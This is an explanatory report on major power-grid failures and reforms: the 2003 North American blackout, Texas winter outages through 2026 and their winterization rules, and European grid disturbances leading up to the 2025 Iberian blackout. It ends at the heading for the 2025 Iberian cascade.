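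Just before 4:06 the overloaded Sammis–Star line tripped, closing the main path for power from eastern into northern Ohio. Protective relays then disconnected lines and generators in one area after another, faster than anyone could respond. By 4:13 most of the Northeast was dark. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

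NERC identified seven breaches of its rules. For example, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a secure state within 30 minutes of losing a line, and did not warn its neighbours of the emergency. But NERC had no authority to penalise anyone, several of its rules were vague, and it had no specific requirements for managing trees near power lines.

### The same causes in earlier blackouts

The Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with seven earlier disturbances: the 1965 and 1977 blackouts, three in the West in 1982 and 1996, one in the upper Midwest and Ontario in 1998, and a group of near misses in the Northeast in 1999. It found eight factors that the 2003 blackout shared with some of these. One concerns reactive power, the part of an alternating current that supports voltage and that generators must supply close to where customers need it.

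| Recurring factor | Earlier example | In 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines touching trees | 1977; July and August 1996 | Trees disconnected three 345-kV lines and one 138-kV line |
| Overestimated reactive power from generators | 1999: some generators could not reach their rated output in the heat | FirstEnergy did not properly monitor its reserves |
| Operators unable to see the whole system | 1982: the volume and format of data hid the extent of the trouble | Alarms failed at FirstEnergy, and MISO's model was out of use |
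| Operation outside safe limits | August 1996: operators spent about an hour unaware that the system was insecure | FirstEnergy did not study what another loss would do |
| Poorly coordinated protection | 1982: separation schemes acted slowly or not as planned | Relays helped spread the failure |
| Poor communication | Several events: neighbours did not hear about outages | FirstEnergy did not declare an emergency to other utilities |
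| Missing safety nets | August 1996: a protective scheme was out of service | Cleveland and Akron lacked adequate automatic load shedding for low voltage |
| Inadequate training | 1977: the operator did not shed load | FirstEnergy's operators were unprepared for an emergency |

The Task Force estimated that the August 1996 blackout would have cut off less than 7,200 MW of demand, instead of 28,000 MW, if the safety net had been working.

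This table supports only limited conclusions, because poor training and communication are such broad faults that an investigator could probably find them in almost any large failure. A comparison of blackouts also leaves out most of the occasions when operators did the right thing. The Task Force describes one such occasion, on 3 July 1996. The day before, a line in Idaho had sagged into a tree and set off a blackout that affected two million people. When similar trouble began on 3 July, an operator contained it by manually cutting off some customers near Boise.

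Trees are the most damning entry because the earlier advice about them was so specific. Investigators of previous blackouts had told utilities to inspect the land under their lines after good growing seasons and to think hard before cutting maintenance budgets. Utilities had little time to act in the five weeks between the tree contact of July 1996 and the larger blackout that August, but they then had seven years before the 2003 blackout. NERC had no effective process for tracking whether anyone carried out such recommendations, although some regional councils had built their own.

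### From recommendation to law

The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for non-compliance. The Task Force called on Congress to pass the reliability provisions in two pending energy bills. Its second recommendation was to fund NERC in a way that made it independent of the companies it oversaw.

FERC outlined a new reliability policy on 14 April 2004, nine days after the Task Force published its findings, but it needed Congress to make the standards binding. The reliability provisions were part of much larger energy legislation, which had stalled in the Senate over unrelated disputes, including one about lawsuits against makers of a petrol additive. President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005, almost two years after the blackout.

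In July 2006, FERC certified NERC as the standard-setter under the act. FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day and has since risen with inflation.

Regulators soon used the new power. On 26 February 2008 an engineer looking for a fault in a switch near Miami turned off the local protection, and a short circuit led to a blackout that cut off 3,650 MW of demand. The utility, Florida Power & Light, agreed the following year to pay $25 million. This is good evidence of enforcement, but not of how far the threat of fines changed other companies' behaviour.

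The two governments also followed up on the 2003 recommendations more deliberately than NERC had after earlier blackouts. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), the American and Canadian leaders of the investigation published a report on the first year's progress just before the blackout's anniversary. The department lists a final report on carrying out the recommendations, dated 3 October 2006. This final report came eight months before the first standards became enforceable, so it could not show whether binding rules worked.

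### Whether the tree rule has lasted

Tree trimming is a good test of the new system because it must be repeated as branches grow back, and an inspector can measure the distance between a branch and a wire. NERC's vegetation standard, FAC-003, applies to lines of 200 kV and above and to some lower-voltage lines that planners consider critical. Owners must keep a minimum clearance, inspect their lines every year and complete an annual plan of work. In the current version, letting a tree grow into the minimum clearance is a violation even if the line stays in service.

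The rule therefore does well on adoption and endurance. It has been binding for almost two decades, and NERC has revised it several times. It also covers the largest lines, both old and new, unlike the rule on ship collisions, which left the Key Bridge exempt.

Performance is harder to judge because there is no good baseline. NERC began collecting reports of tree-related outages nationally only after the 2003 blackout. The best measure would be the number of outages caused by trees growing up into lines, because these nearly always mean that the owner missed something. It would exclude outages caused by trees that a storm blows in from outside the cleared corridor, which trimming inside the corridor cannot prevent.

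Large blackouts are a cruder measure with a longer history. In the 38 years covered by the Task Force's comparison, trees helped to start or spread major blackouts in three separate years: 1977, 1996 and 2003. The best-known failures since 2007 had other origins. Florida's began with the disabled protection, a blackout in Arizona and southern California in September 2011 began with a technician's switching mistake, and the Texas crisis of 2021 was a result of extreme cold. An apparently clean record since 2007 is encouraging, but luck could explain it. If the old rate of three in 38 years had continued, with the events independent of one another, the chance of 19 years without a tree-related blackout would be

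e^(−19 × 3/38) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%.

The case for the standard therefore depends more on how directly the standard deals with the cause than on the absence of a disaster. Keeping branches away from a wire prevents this type of short circuit, and the law now requires the wire's owner to do it.

Binding rules seem to have done less to fix the other factors in the table. The 2011 blackout, four years after the standards became enforceable, cut off about 2.7 million customers. Investigators again found that operators had not planned properly for the loss of a line and could not see enough of the neighbouring systems. One blackout is not enough to show that the rules on planning and monitoring failed, but an operator's awareness of a developing emergency is much harder to check than the height of a tree.

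The vegetation standard also leaves out the lines along ordinary streets, where state regulators and local utilities decide how much trimming to do. Most household power cuts start on these lines, so customers who lose power in every storm may have noticed no improvement since 2003. The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to prevent cascades, because a fault on a street usually affects only the surrounding area. The 200-kV threshold is more debatable. It exempts most 138-kV lines, and the failure of 138-kV lines in Ohio overloaded Sammis–Star in 2003.

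### Why 2003 led to binding rules and 1965 did not

The size of the blackouts does little to explain the shift from voluntary to binding rules. The 1965 blackout affected about 14% of the combined population of the United States and Canada, and the 2003 blackout about 16%.

A better explanation for the delay in adopting binding rules is that the voluntary approach was still untried in 1965. Investigators had traced the failure to a relay and to weak coordination between utilities, and it was reasonable to think that utilities could correct both by working together. Many had already started, and the Federal Power Commission considered a recurrence a remote possibility. When the commission asked for a law in 1967, the industry could point to its new councils as an alternative. By 2003 the councils had been in place for 35 years, and the Task Force could list rules that companies had broken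 without penalty and earlier investigators' recommendations that had had little effect.

Competition in electricity markets had also brought in more companies, and the Task Force noted that utilities had become less willing to spend on transmission reliability when it did not raise their revenues. A company that trimmed its trees carefully could still lose power because a neighbouring company had not. This probably helps explain why many people in the industry, and at NERC itself, now supported mandatory standards.

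Having a bill ready helped but was not enough, since the commission had one in 1967. The later proposal, which dated back to 1998, had a better chance because many of the companies it would bind supported it. The provisions might have passed in 2005 even without a blackout, as part of an energy bill that the government wanted for other reasons. The blackout made them much harder to drop, but this came after 38 years of voluntary rules and several failures under them.

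## Texas and winter cold: findings not enforced after 2011, rules after 2021

The reliability standards that became enforceable in 2007 covered trees under power lines but not freezing pipes at power stations. Cold weather forced operators in Texas to cut off customers in 1989, 2011 and 2021. State officials found the main weakness after the 1989 freeze, but no rule required owners to correct it until after the 2021 freeze, in which at least 210 people died.

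### How cold shuts down power stations and gas wells

Many gas and coal units boil water to drive a turbine, and their control systems need to know how much water is in the steam drum, the vessel where steam separates from water. FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) explains how they measure it. Two narrow water-filled pipes, called sensing lines, connect an instrument to the bottom and the top of the drum. The difference in pressure between them is roughly

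Δp = ρg(H − h),

where ρ is the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity, H the height of the water standing in the upper line and h the water level in the drum. The water in these lines does not flow, so it freezes easily. Ice then blocks the pressure, the instrument gives a false reading, and the control system shuts down the unit to protect it. In February 2011 a false reading of high water shut down a 785 MW coal unit in this way.

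Designers in the Southwest usually leave boilers and turbines in the open so that heat does not build up in summer. These plants therefore need winterization, meaning heating, insulation and enclosures that let them run in severe cold. Plants usually heat their pipes with electric cables fixed along them, known as heat tracing. This equipment needs upkeep. At one Texas plant in 2011, the sensing lines had heat tracing, but safety breakers cut the power to the cables and the plant lost two units. At another, staff had unplugged some oil heaters in the summer of 2009 and never plugged them back in.

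Cold also disrupts the gas supply. Gas comes out of the ground with a little water, which can freeze and block the well. Trucks haul the rest away, and if ice closes the roads, the storage tanks fill and the well shuts down automatically. Many pumps and compressors also run on electricity from the grid that the gas helps to power. If operators cut power to gas facilities when they shed load, gas pressure falls and more power stations may fail.

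This loop also occurred in 2011. Producers in the Permian Basin of west Texas and New Mexico attributed 29% of their lost output to power cuts, and those around Fort Worth attributed 27%. One producer, Occidental, had signed up as a customer that ERCOT could disconnect in an emergency, so ERCOT reduced the gas supply when it cut power to protect the grid.

### The 1989 freeze and its repeat in 2011

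In December 1989 the temperature fell to −1°F (−18°C) in Dallas and 7°F (−14°C) in Houston, and ERCOT ordered rolling blackouts across its system for the first time. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's power companies, investigated. In a November 1990 report quoted by the advocacy blog Texas Vox, the commission found that the most common technical faults were broken or inadequate heat tracing and poor insulation on sensing lines. It added that only another deep freeze would show whether the utilities' repairs were good enough. Its recommendations were voluntary, and over time plants stopped following them.

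The next comparable freeze came in February 2011. Dallas was warmer this time, at 13°F (−11°C), but 193 generating units failed or had to reduce output over two days, and 3.2 million ERCOT customers lost power in rotating cuts. If the whole grid had collapsed, recovery might have been slow, because nearly half of the units that ERCOT relied on to restart it were down for maintenance or failed during the storm.

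FERC and NERC staff compared the 1989 and 2011 events and found that frozen instruments had affected 34 units in 1989 and 61 in 2011. At least 56 units had failed in 1989. Of the 43 still in service in 2011, 26 (60%) had trouble again. Those units were at least 21 years old by then, so age probably accounts for some of the repeat failures. But most of the problems in 2011 involved the same types of equipment that had failed in 1989, and the owners had received accurate forecasts of the storm.

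Cold weather returned a week later, on 10 February 2011. Demand set a new winter record, but ERCOT did not have to cut power to any customers. FERC and NERC staff attributed this to less severe weather and to the many repairs from the previous week that were still in place. The same two explanations compete in almost every assessment of Texas winters since 2021.

### A decade of plans and guidance

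In May 2011 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 1133, which required the utility commission to review power companies' emergency plans and report on how well the companies had prepared for severe weather. The commission hired the consultancy Quanta Technology, which found that many plans covered fires, chemical spills and bomb threats but not extreme weather (*Report on Extreme Weather Preparedness Best Practices*, 2012). Plans that did cover weather tended to focus more on protecting staff and equipment than on keeping the plant running. About 47% of the 119 detailed plans included a cold-weather checklist, and the plans did not consistently include the lessons of 2011.

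Quanta Technology believed that many generators had made improvements without adding them to their plans, so the plans may not show all the work that was done. ERCOT also held workshops on winterization, began checking whether plants were following their winter practices, and started including extreme scenarios in its seasonal planning.

The larger weakness was that the utility commission could not act against a generator for failing to carry out its emergency plan unless the company broke other rules as a result. Quanta recommended that the commission specify 11 topics for every plan to cover, but advised it to weigh tighter requirements against the high prices that already rewarded plants for running in a crisis.

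At the national level, NERC and its regional bodies also relied on guidance and annual workshops. In January 2014 a polar vortex disabled power stations across much of the country, and operators cut off up to 300 MW of demand. NERC staff advised owners to review their winter procedures and follow its voluntary guideline. In January 2018 cold weather disabled about 15,600 MW in the south-central states. Operators did not cut off any customers, but MISO calculated that losing one more large unit would have forced it to do so.

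In July 2019, after the 2018 cold-weather event, FERC and NERC staff recommended considering a mandatory standard for winter preparation. FERC approved the first resulting changes in 2021, after the next freeze.

### February 2021

ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues on 28 January 2021 that mid-February temperatures might resemble those of 2011. On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW, and power stations then began failing faster than operators could replace their output. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reconstructs the following hours.

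ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. More generating units failed, and the frequency kept falling until it crossed a critical threshold. If it had stayed below that threshold for nine minutes, protective relays would have disconnected another 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. Operators raised the frequency back above the threshold after a little over four minutes by cutting off more customers. The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

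The same cold hit two neighbouring systems, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the southern part of MISO, which failed less badly, partly because they could import electricity from regions with milder weather. MISO was importing nearly 13,000 MW at one point, while ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW. At the worst moment, 61,305 MW of generation was unavailable across the three areas. The maximum load shedding in each area adds up to 23,418 MW, the largest total US operators have ever ordered.

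FERC and NERC staff cite a count of at least 210 deaths, most of them connected with the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses that the cold made worse. Independent estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the time of year, are much higher. They probably include deaths that officials did not attribute to the storm, which are hard to identify individually.

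Freezing caused 44.2% of the generating failures across the three areas, and fuel problems, mostly involving gas, caused 31.4%. In 2011, by contrast, gas shortages had disabled few power stations, and investigators had left most of the problem for further study. Power losses at wells and other gas facilities accounted for 21.5% of the fall in gas production in 2021, although some of these losses came from fallen lines rather than load shedding.

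The cold was severe, but Houston had been slightly colder in 1989. The finding most damaging to plant owners is that 81% of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures above the minimum the unit was supposedly built to withstand. FERC estimated that protecting just four types of component could have reduced outages in ERCOT, presumably those caused by freezing, by 67%. Twenty-six generating units in ERCOT still had no winterization plan.

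### Binding rules for power stations and some gas suppliers

Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 3 in June 2021. The law requires power stations and transmission companies to prepare for severe weather, makes ERCOT inspect them and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The utility commission adopted its first rule under the law that October. It required generators to carry out the winter recommendations in Quanta's 2012 report.

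ERCOT has carried out 4,079 inspections over four winters and three summers since the 2021 storm, popularly called Uri, according to Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. Of these, 2,646 were at power plants and similar facilities. Texas had no comparable checking after 1989 or 2011. The inspectors have also updated their guidance after new failures. In February 2025, a low oil level shut down a transformer at one facility. The faulty part was not on the owner's list of critical components, and nobody had responded to an alarm that reached a remote control centre a day earlier. ERCOT now tells owners to add such parts to their lists and train staff to act on the alarms.

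Gas suppliers got rules later, and the rules cover fewer of them. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, adopted a winter-preparation rule on 30 August 2022, 18 months after the blackouts, according to FERC's *Tracking of Responses to Recommendations* (2022). The rule applies only to facilities that officials have designated as critical and placed on a map of the electricity supply chain. The map, adopted in April 2022, also helps utilities avoid cutting power to the gas facilities that power stations depend on. In 2024 FERC approved a national standard that requires grid operators to give critical gas facilities similar priority. But in most of North America, protecting wells and gas processing plants from freezing is still voluntary.

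The federal standard for power stations, EOP-012, applies in Texas as well and has gone through three versions:

- FERC approved the first version in February 2023, but found it unclear about which plants it covered and open-ended about when they had to comply.
- The second version followed in October 2024. FERC ordered NERC to tighten its requirements for correcting problems.
- The third version took effect on 1 October 2025. It gives owners 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment. New units that enter service from October 2027 must be able to run in extreme cold from their first day.

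If the 48 months began when the third version took effect, some of the work would not be due until October 2029, more than eight years after the blackouts. Owners can also claim that a technical constraint prevents them from complying. The latest version removed vague wording about cost from the definition of a constraint, and enforcement staff must now validate each claim and review it every 36 months.

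The definition of extreme cold is also less demanding than it may sound. Each plant's threshold is the temperature that the coldest 0.2% of winter hours fall below, using local records since 2000. A winter has about 2,160 hours, so the threshold leaves out an average of

0.002 × 2,160 ≈ 4.3 hours per winter.

This matters because the hours below the threshold tend to come together in the worst storms rather than being spread evenly. In Knoxville, Tennessee, temperatures during the December 2022 storm were below the threshold for about five hours and then, after a brief rise, for another 20. The records also start in 2000, so they exclude the 1989 freeze. Brad Burns of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has advised owners to treat the threshold as a minimum and prepare for colder weather.

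Senate Bill 3 and EOP-012 do not address the Texas grid's isolation. As of December 2022, new links with a combined capacity of 3,500 MW were still only proposed.

### The storms since 2021

Four later periods of severe cold offer some evidence on whether the reforms work. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott disabled 90,500 MW of generating capacity in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering roughly the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada, except Texas and Quebec. Utilities in the Southeast cut off 5,400 MW of demand. ERCOT, where winterization was already compulsory, ordered no cuts. Texas also avoided load shedding in January 2024, in January and February 2025, and during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026.

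The published megawatt figures cover different areas and need careful handling:

| Event | Area | Generation unavailable (MW) | Load shedding (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1989 | ERCOT | 11,809 | 1,710 |
| February 2011 | ERCOT | 14,702 | 4,900 |
| February 2021 | ERCOT | About 34,000, averaged over two days | 20,000 |
| February 2021 | ERCOT, SPP and MISO South | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| December 2022 | Eastern Interconnection | 90,500 | 5,400 |
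| January 2024, January 2025 and February 2025 | ERCOT, without wind and solar | About 8,000–10,000 in each storm | None |
| January 2025 | Eastern Interconnection and ERCOT | 71,022 | None |

Within ERCOT, the 2021 outages were roughly twice as large as those of 2011. The ratio is approximate because ERCOT's 2021 figure of 34,000 MW includes units already out of service before the storm. The 2021 federal report describes that year's outages as more than four times as large, but it compares three areas in 2021 with ERCOT alone in 2011. Similarly, the 90,500 MW lost during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 does not mean that Elliott was worse than the 2021 storm, because the Eastern Interconnection is far larger.

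The most useful comparison is between outages within ERCOT. At plants other than wind and solar, outages peaked above 30,000 MW in 2021 but stayed at around 8,000–10,000 MW in each of three storms in 2024 and 2025, according to figures from ERCOT's head of weatherization reported by Power Magazine. These figures alone don't show how much of the reduction is due to winterization.

### Why the results improved

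Officials and analysts have suggested other explanations, including milder weather, new batteries, federal emergency orders and the closure of schools and businesses. Most of these can explain why operators did not have to cut off customers, but not why fewer power stations failed.

ERCOT told federal reviewers that batteries supplied 3,800 MW at peak times in January 2025, Utility Dive reported. That is almost as large as the cuts ERCOT ordered in 2011. Batteries add supply to the grid, but they do not keep sensing lines at other power plants from freezing.

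Closures had a similar effect during Fern. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes the lower-than-forecast demand partly to closed schools and businesses and partly to cloud cover that kept some areas slightly warmer than expected. ERCOT did not issue an emergency alert or ask customers to save electricity, so it probably had some spare capacity. It is hard to know how much would have remained on a colder working day.

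Emergency orders are more contentious. The US Department of Energy issued 20 during Fern, two of them for Texas. These orders can let a plant exceed its pollution limits or keep running past its planned closure. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic, and some other operators said the plants concerned contributed materially. But Grid Strategies' *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* concludes that coal plants that the department had kept open provided minimal support. Its evidence comes from other regions, and neither view reveals much about Texas, where ERCOT never declared an emergency.

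Milder weather is the strongest alternative to winterization as an explanation for the recent results, because it reduces both demand and plant failures. Developments Today's *Post-Uri reforms showed progress, not closure* quotes a report on Fern that found the reforms had not yet been tested at 2021 temperatures. This is an important limitation, but good performance in moderate cold is still some evidence of improvement. Before the reforms, Texas plants often failed in weather that their owners said they could handle, and the 2011 freeze caused blackouts although it was less cold than the one in 1989. Comparing the same plants at the same temperatures and wind speeds would be more informative than the totals.

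MISO's experience also offers some evidence that winterization works. MISO lost about 21,000 MW in each of February 2021 and December 2022, before FERC had approved the first version of EOP-012. In January 2025, with the second version in place, its losses peaked at about 9,000 MW. Owners had meanwhile raised the share of capacity rated to run below 0°F (−18°C), according to MISO's surveys. The storms were not identical, so this evidence is only suggestive.

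Better operations have supplemented winterization. ERCOT now starts some plants before a storm arrives, which keeps them warm and reveals faults while there is still time to fix them. It also keeps more generation in reserve, and some gas plants have added backup fuel on site.

Winterization probably accounts for a good part of the fall in plant failures, though the evidence does not support a precise share. The rules directly affect the parts that failed in 1989, 2011 and 2021, and it would be surprising if thousands of inspections had made no difference. The improvement in gas supply is harder to credit to regulation, because most gas producers outside Texas have no duty to winterize. US gas production fell by about 13% at its lowest point during Fern, compared with 28% in February 2021.

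### A near miss, and the winters ahead

In September 2026 FERC and NERC published a joint review of Fern and the storm that followed, Gianna. They found that generator outages were about as large as in January 2025 but performance was better than in earlier storms. They credited previous recommendations, the new standards, earlier preparation and the emergency orders. Their review is the most authoritative account so far, but FERC and NERC were partly assessing their own standards.

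NERC's chief executive was more guarded. In *Winter Storm Fern Lessons*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee in March, Robb (2026) called Fern a "near-miss event". Grid operators had declared 26 energy emergency alerts, two of them at the highest level, and Robb warned that a larger, longer or colder storm could have ended very differently. His assessment is compatible with ERCOT's positive account, because he was describing conditions across the Midwest, Northeast and South. He was judging how little margin remained, and that judgment can be right even though no operator had to shed load.

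In Texas, the main worry is that winter demand may grow faster than the supply available to meet it. ERCOT has added a lot of solar power and batteries, which have made summers much safer, but Robb argued that they are "not very effective" in winter. According to ERCOT (2026), the riskiest hours are from 6 to 9 in the morning and again in the evening, when demand is high and there is little or no sun. Batteries can help for a few hours, as they did in January 2025, but during a freeze that lasts for days they need spare electricity to recharge.

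NERC listed ERCOT among seven areas with elevated risk for the winter of 2025–26. ERCOT used its own model to estimate a 1.13% chance of an energy emergency in February 2026. The two assessments may be compatible, since an elevated risk can still be small, but ERCOT's estimate depends on how many plants it assumes will fail in a severe freeze. Walton (2026) reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that NERC's outlook for the following winter warned of pipeline and transmission constraints in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England.

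ERCOT forecasts that demand could double by 2032, with data centres among the main causes (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). Such forecasts are uncertain because developers may never build some of the projects. But if demand grows that fast, Texas could run short of power on a winter morning even if every existing plant keeps running.

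## European grid disturbances from 2006 to the 2025 Iberian blackout

Most of continental Europe shares a single grid that crosses more than 20 national borders, whereas Texas can write winter rules for its own grid. In 2006, a switching decision in northern Germany split the European grid and cut off customers as far away as Portugal. The main reforms took about a decade to become binding EU law. Automatic defences contained the disturbance when the grid split again in 2021, but they did not prevent a new kind of total blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

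### 4 November 2006: a ship on the river Ems

A German shipyard asked E.ON Netz, one of the country's transmission operators, to switch off a 380-kV line in the early hours of 5 November 2006 so that a new cruise ship could travel down the Ems to the sea. E.ON Netz and two neighbouring operators, RWE TSO and the Dutch company TenneT, checked the plan and found that the grid would be heavily loaded but secure. They agreed to limit power exports to the Netherlands during those hours.

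On 3 November the shipyard asked to move the switching forward by three hours, to 10 p.m. on 4 November. E.ON Netz agreed but did not tell its neighbours until 7 p.m. that evening, when it was too late to reduce the exports. UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by the association of grid operators that preceded ENTSO-E, reconstructs the rest:

1. At 21:38 and 21:39 E.ON Netz switched off the line's two circuits. Its staff assumed, without doing the calculation, that the grid could still survive the loss of another line.
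2. Much of the power moved to a line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf, which connected E.ON Netz to RWE TSO. Protection at E.ON's end would disconnect this line at 3,000 amperes, but the setting at RWE's end was 2,100. According to E.ON Netz, its dispatchers did not know this.
3. Soon after 22:05 the current passed RWE's warning level of 1,795 amperes, and at 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action.
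4. At 22:10 E.ON Netz joined two sections of the Landesbergen substation, expecting the current to fall by about 80 amperes. Again nobody had done the calculation. The current rose by 67 amperes, and the line tripped.
5. Over the next 15 seconds, lines tripped one after another from northern Germany to the Balkans, and the grid split into three.

The western area had been importing 8,940 MW from the east. Without this power, its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 Hz in eight seconds, and operators cut off roughly 17,000 MW of demand, nearly all of it automatically. This was almost twice the missing imports because about 10,900 MW of generation in the west also disconnected. Much of this generation was wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants, which usually did not have to stay connected below 49.5 Hz. More than 15 million households lost power.

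The north-eastern area had too much generation, and its frequency reached about 51.4 Hz. Generators that had disconnected then reconnected automatically while operators were trying to reduce output. The south-eastern area was only about 800 MW short, and its frequency fell to 49.7 Hz. Operators rejoined the three areas after 38 minutes and restored normal supply within two hours.

Load shedding therefore did its job, and UCTE credited it with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. The investigators put the main blame on E.ON Netz's breach of the N-1 rule and on poor coordination between operators. They made five recommendations:

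- Operators should simulate failures outside their own areas and run N-1 checks regularly in real time.
- UCTE should write a master plan for emergencies, and operators should allow for generators dropping out when they set their load shedding.
- Neighbouring operators should train together and share data and security analyses.
- UCTE should build a platform showing the state of the whole grid in real time.
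- Governments and regulators should give operators more control over generation and better data about it. Plants on local networks should meet the same frequency and voltage requirements as large ones, including plants already in service.

### Coordination first, binding codes later

UCTE's operating handbook had been contractually binding on its members since 2005. But UCTE only began testing compliance in 2006, with a pilot project, and no European regulator enforced the rules. John Mogg, who headed the council of European energy regulators, said the blackout showed the need for "proper regulatory oversight", Agence Europe reported.

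Grid operators acted fairly quickly on the changes they could make themselves. In 2008 two groups of operators founded Coreso and the body now called TSCNET, which check whether a failure in one country would overload lines in another. Operators also built a shared real-time display of the grid. EU law later made regional centres of this kind compulsory. The centres must now also investigate large incidents, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

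The binding rules took longer. A 2009 EU law gave ENTSO-E its mandate and set up a procedure for writing network codes, which are EU regulations on connecting to the grid and running it. The code for generators followed in 2016, and rules on system operation and emergencies in 2017. The 2017 rules came 11 years after the 2006 split, whereas North America had enforceable standards less than four years after its 2003 blackout. The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because NERC had existing standards to convert and a single federal regulator to approve them for the United States.

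The generator code applies mainly to new plants, a gap like the one in the American bridge rules, although UCTE had asked for existing plants to be included. A national regulator that wants to extend the code to existing plants must first show that the benefits justify the cost.

Investigations have become more independent. An executive of TenneT, one of the three operators involved in the switching, chaired the committee that investigated the 2006 disturbance, which relied on information from the operators and did no auditing of its own. A 2017 EU regulation required an expert panel to investigate the Iberian blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members, including national regulators, and its two leaders came from unaffected operators in Austria and Hungary. Experts from the Spanish and Portuguese operators still took part.

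### The 50.2 Hz retrofit

Germany found another weakness through analysis before it could cause a blackout. From about 2005, German technical rules told small solar installations to disconnect immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless when there were few of them. But by 2011, a small surplus of power on a sunny day could have made more than 10,000 MW disconnect at once, causing a severe shortage. Continental Europe's fast reserves are designed to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

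Frequency had already risen well past 50.2 Hz during the 2006 split, but at night, when solar panels were producing nothing. In July 2012 the German government ordered grid operators to have about 315,000 solar installations larger than 10 kilowatts adjusted, mostly by the end of 2014. Their inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, now reduce output gradually or disconnect at staggered frequencies. Another ordinance in 2015 covered wind turbines and other plants that would disconnect at 49.5 Hz, as many had in 2006.

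The retrofit is unusual because it reached hundreds of thousands of devices already in service, most of them belonging to households, farms and small businesses. It shows that a government can order such a repair before a disaster of exactly that kind has happened. How well it works is still uncertain. When the grid split in January 2021, frequency fell in Germany's part, so the event did not test the new settings for high frequency.

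### Two separations in 2021

On 8 January 2021, large amounts of power were flowing from the Balkans towards north-western Europe. A switch joining two sections of the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia opened because of the high current, other equipment overloaded, and within a minute the continental grid had split in two. On 24 July that year, a wildfire in southern France tripped both circuits of a major line to Spain. The remaining connections overloaded, and the Iberian Peninsula was disconnected from the rest of the grid.

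| Area short of power | Missing imports (MW) | Lowest frequency (Hz) | Load cut | Time to reconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, November 2006 | 8,940 | About 49.0 | About 17,000 MW | 38 minutes |
| North-western Europe, January 2021 | About 6,000 | 49.74 | About 1,700 MW of industrial users under contract; very few others | About an hour |
| Iberia, July 2021 | About 2,500 | 48.68 | More than 4,000 MW, plus pumps | About half an hour |

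The outcome in January 2021 was much better than in 2006, partly because large industrial users in France and Italy disconnected automatically under contract. But the shortfall was also smaller and the area sharing it was larger, so frequency would have fallen less even without reforms. In July 2021 the Iberian Peninsula lost a larger share of its supply. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall in frequency, although some generators disconnected when they should have stayed on.

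Both events suggest that automatic defences against a shortage of power worked well. The evidence on prevention is less favourable. The operators' security calculations in January were far more systematic than E.ON's guesswork in 2006, but ENTSO-E's investigators found that the calculations had not included the failure of the Ernestinovo switch.

### June 2024: trees and a voltage collapse

At 12:09 on 21 June 2024, in hot weather with heavy air-conditioning use, a 400-kV line in Montenegro short-circuited to vegetation. About 12 minutes later, the same thing happened to a line between Albania and Greece. Voltage then collapsed across the region, blacking out Albania, Montenegro, most of Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of the Croatian coast. Operators restored most supplies within a few hours.

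The investigators advised operators to control vegetation better, study voltage stability when planning operations, improve the data in their shared models and consider automatic protection against voltage collapse. The report on the American blackout of 2003 had already called for better vegetation control. Europe has no single counterpart to NERC's vegetation standard, and individual countries largely set their own clearances around power lines. This blackout is therefore further evidence that operators of one grid do not automatically learn from failures on another, even when the lesson is simple.

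### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage was too low in the 2024 collapse but too high in the Iberian blackout ten months later. The reason for the high voltage has to do with reactive power, the part of the current that supports voltage but does no useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

A transmission line does both. For each of its three phases, the net amount it supplies is roughly

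Q = ωCV² − ωLI²,

where V is the voltage, I the current, C and L the line's capacitance and inductance, and ω is 2π times the frequency. A heavily loaded line has a large current and absorbs reactive power, whereas a lightly loaded one supplies it. If current falls, the line supplies more, which raises the voltage, and a higher voltage makes it supply still more. Other equipment has to absorb the surplus, or the voltage can run away.

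Spain had three main means of absorbing excess reactive power on 28 April 2025, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes weaknesses in each. Conventional power stations can adjust to the voltage automatically, but some absorbed less than the rules required. The rules required them to stay close to a target for only 75% of the time, with no financial penalty for missing it, and did not specify how they should respond to sudden changes.

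Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when their output fell. The third means was the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power when connected. Spanish operators switched these by hand, which took time.

### 28 April 2025: the cascade

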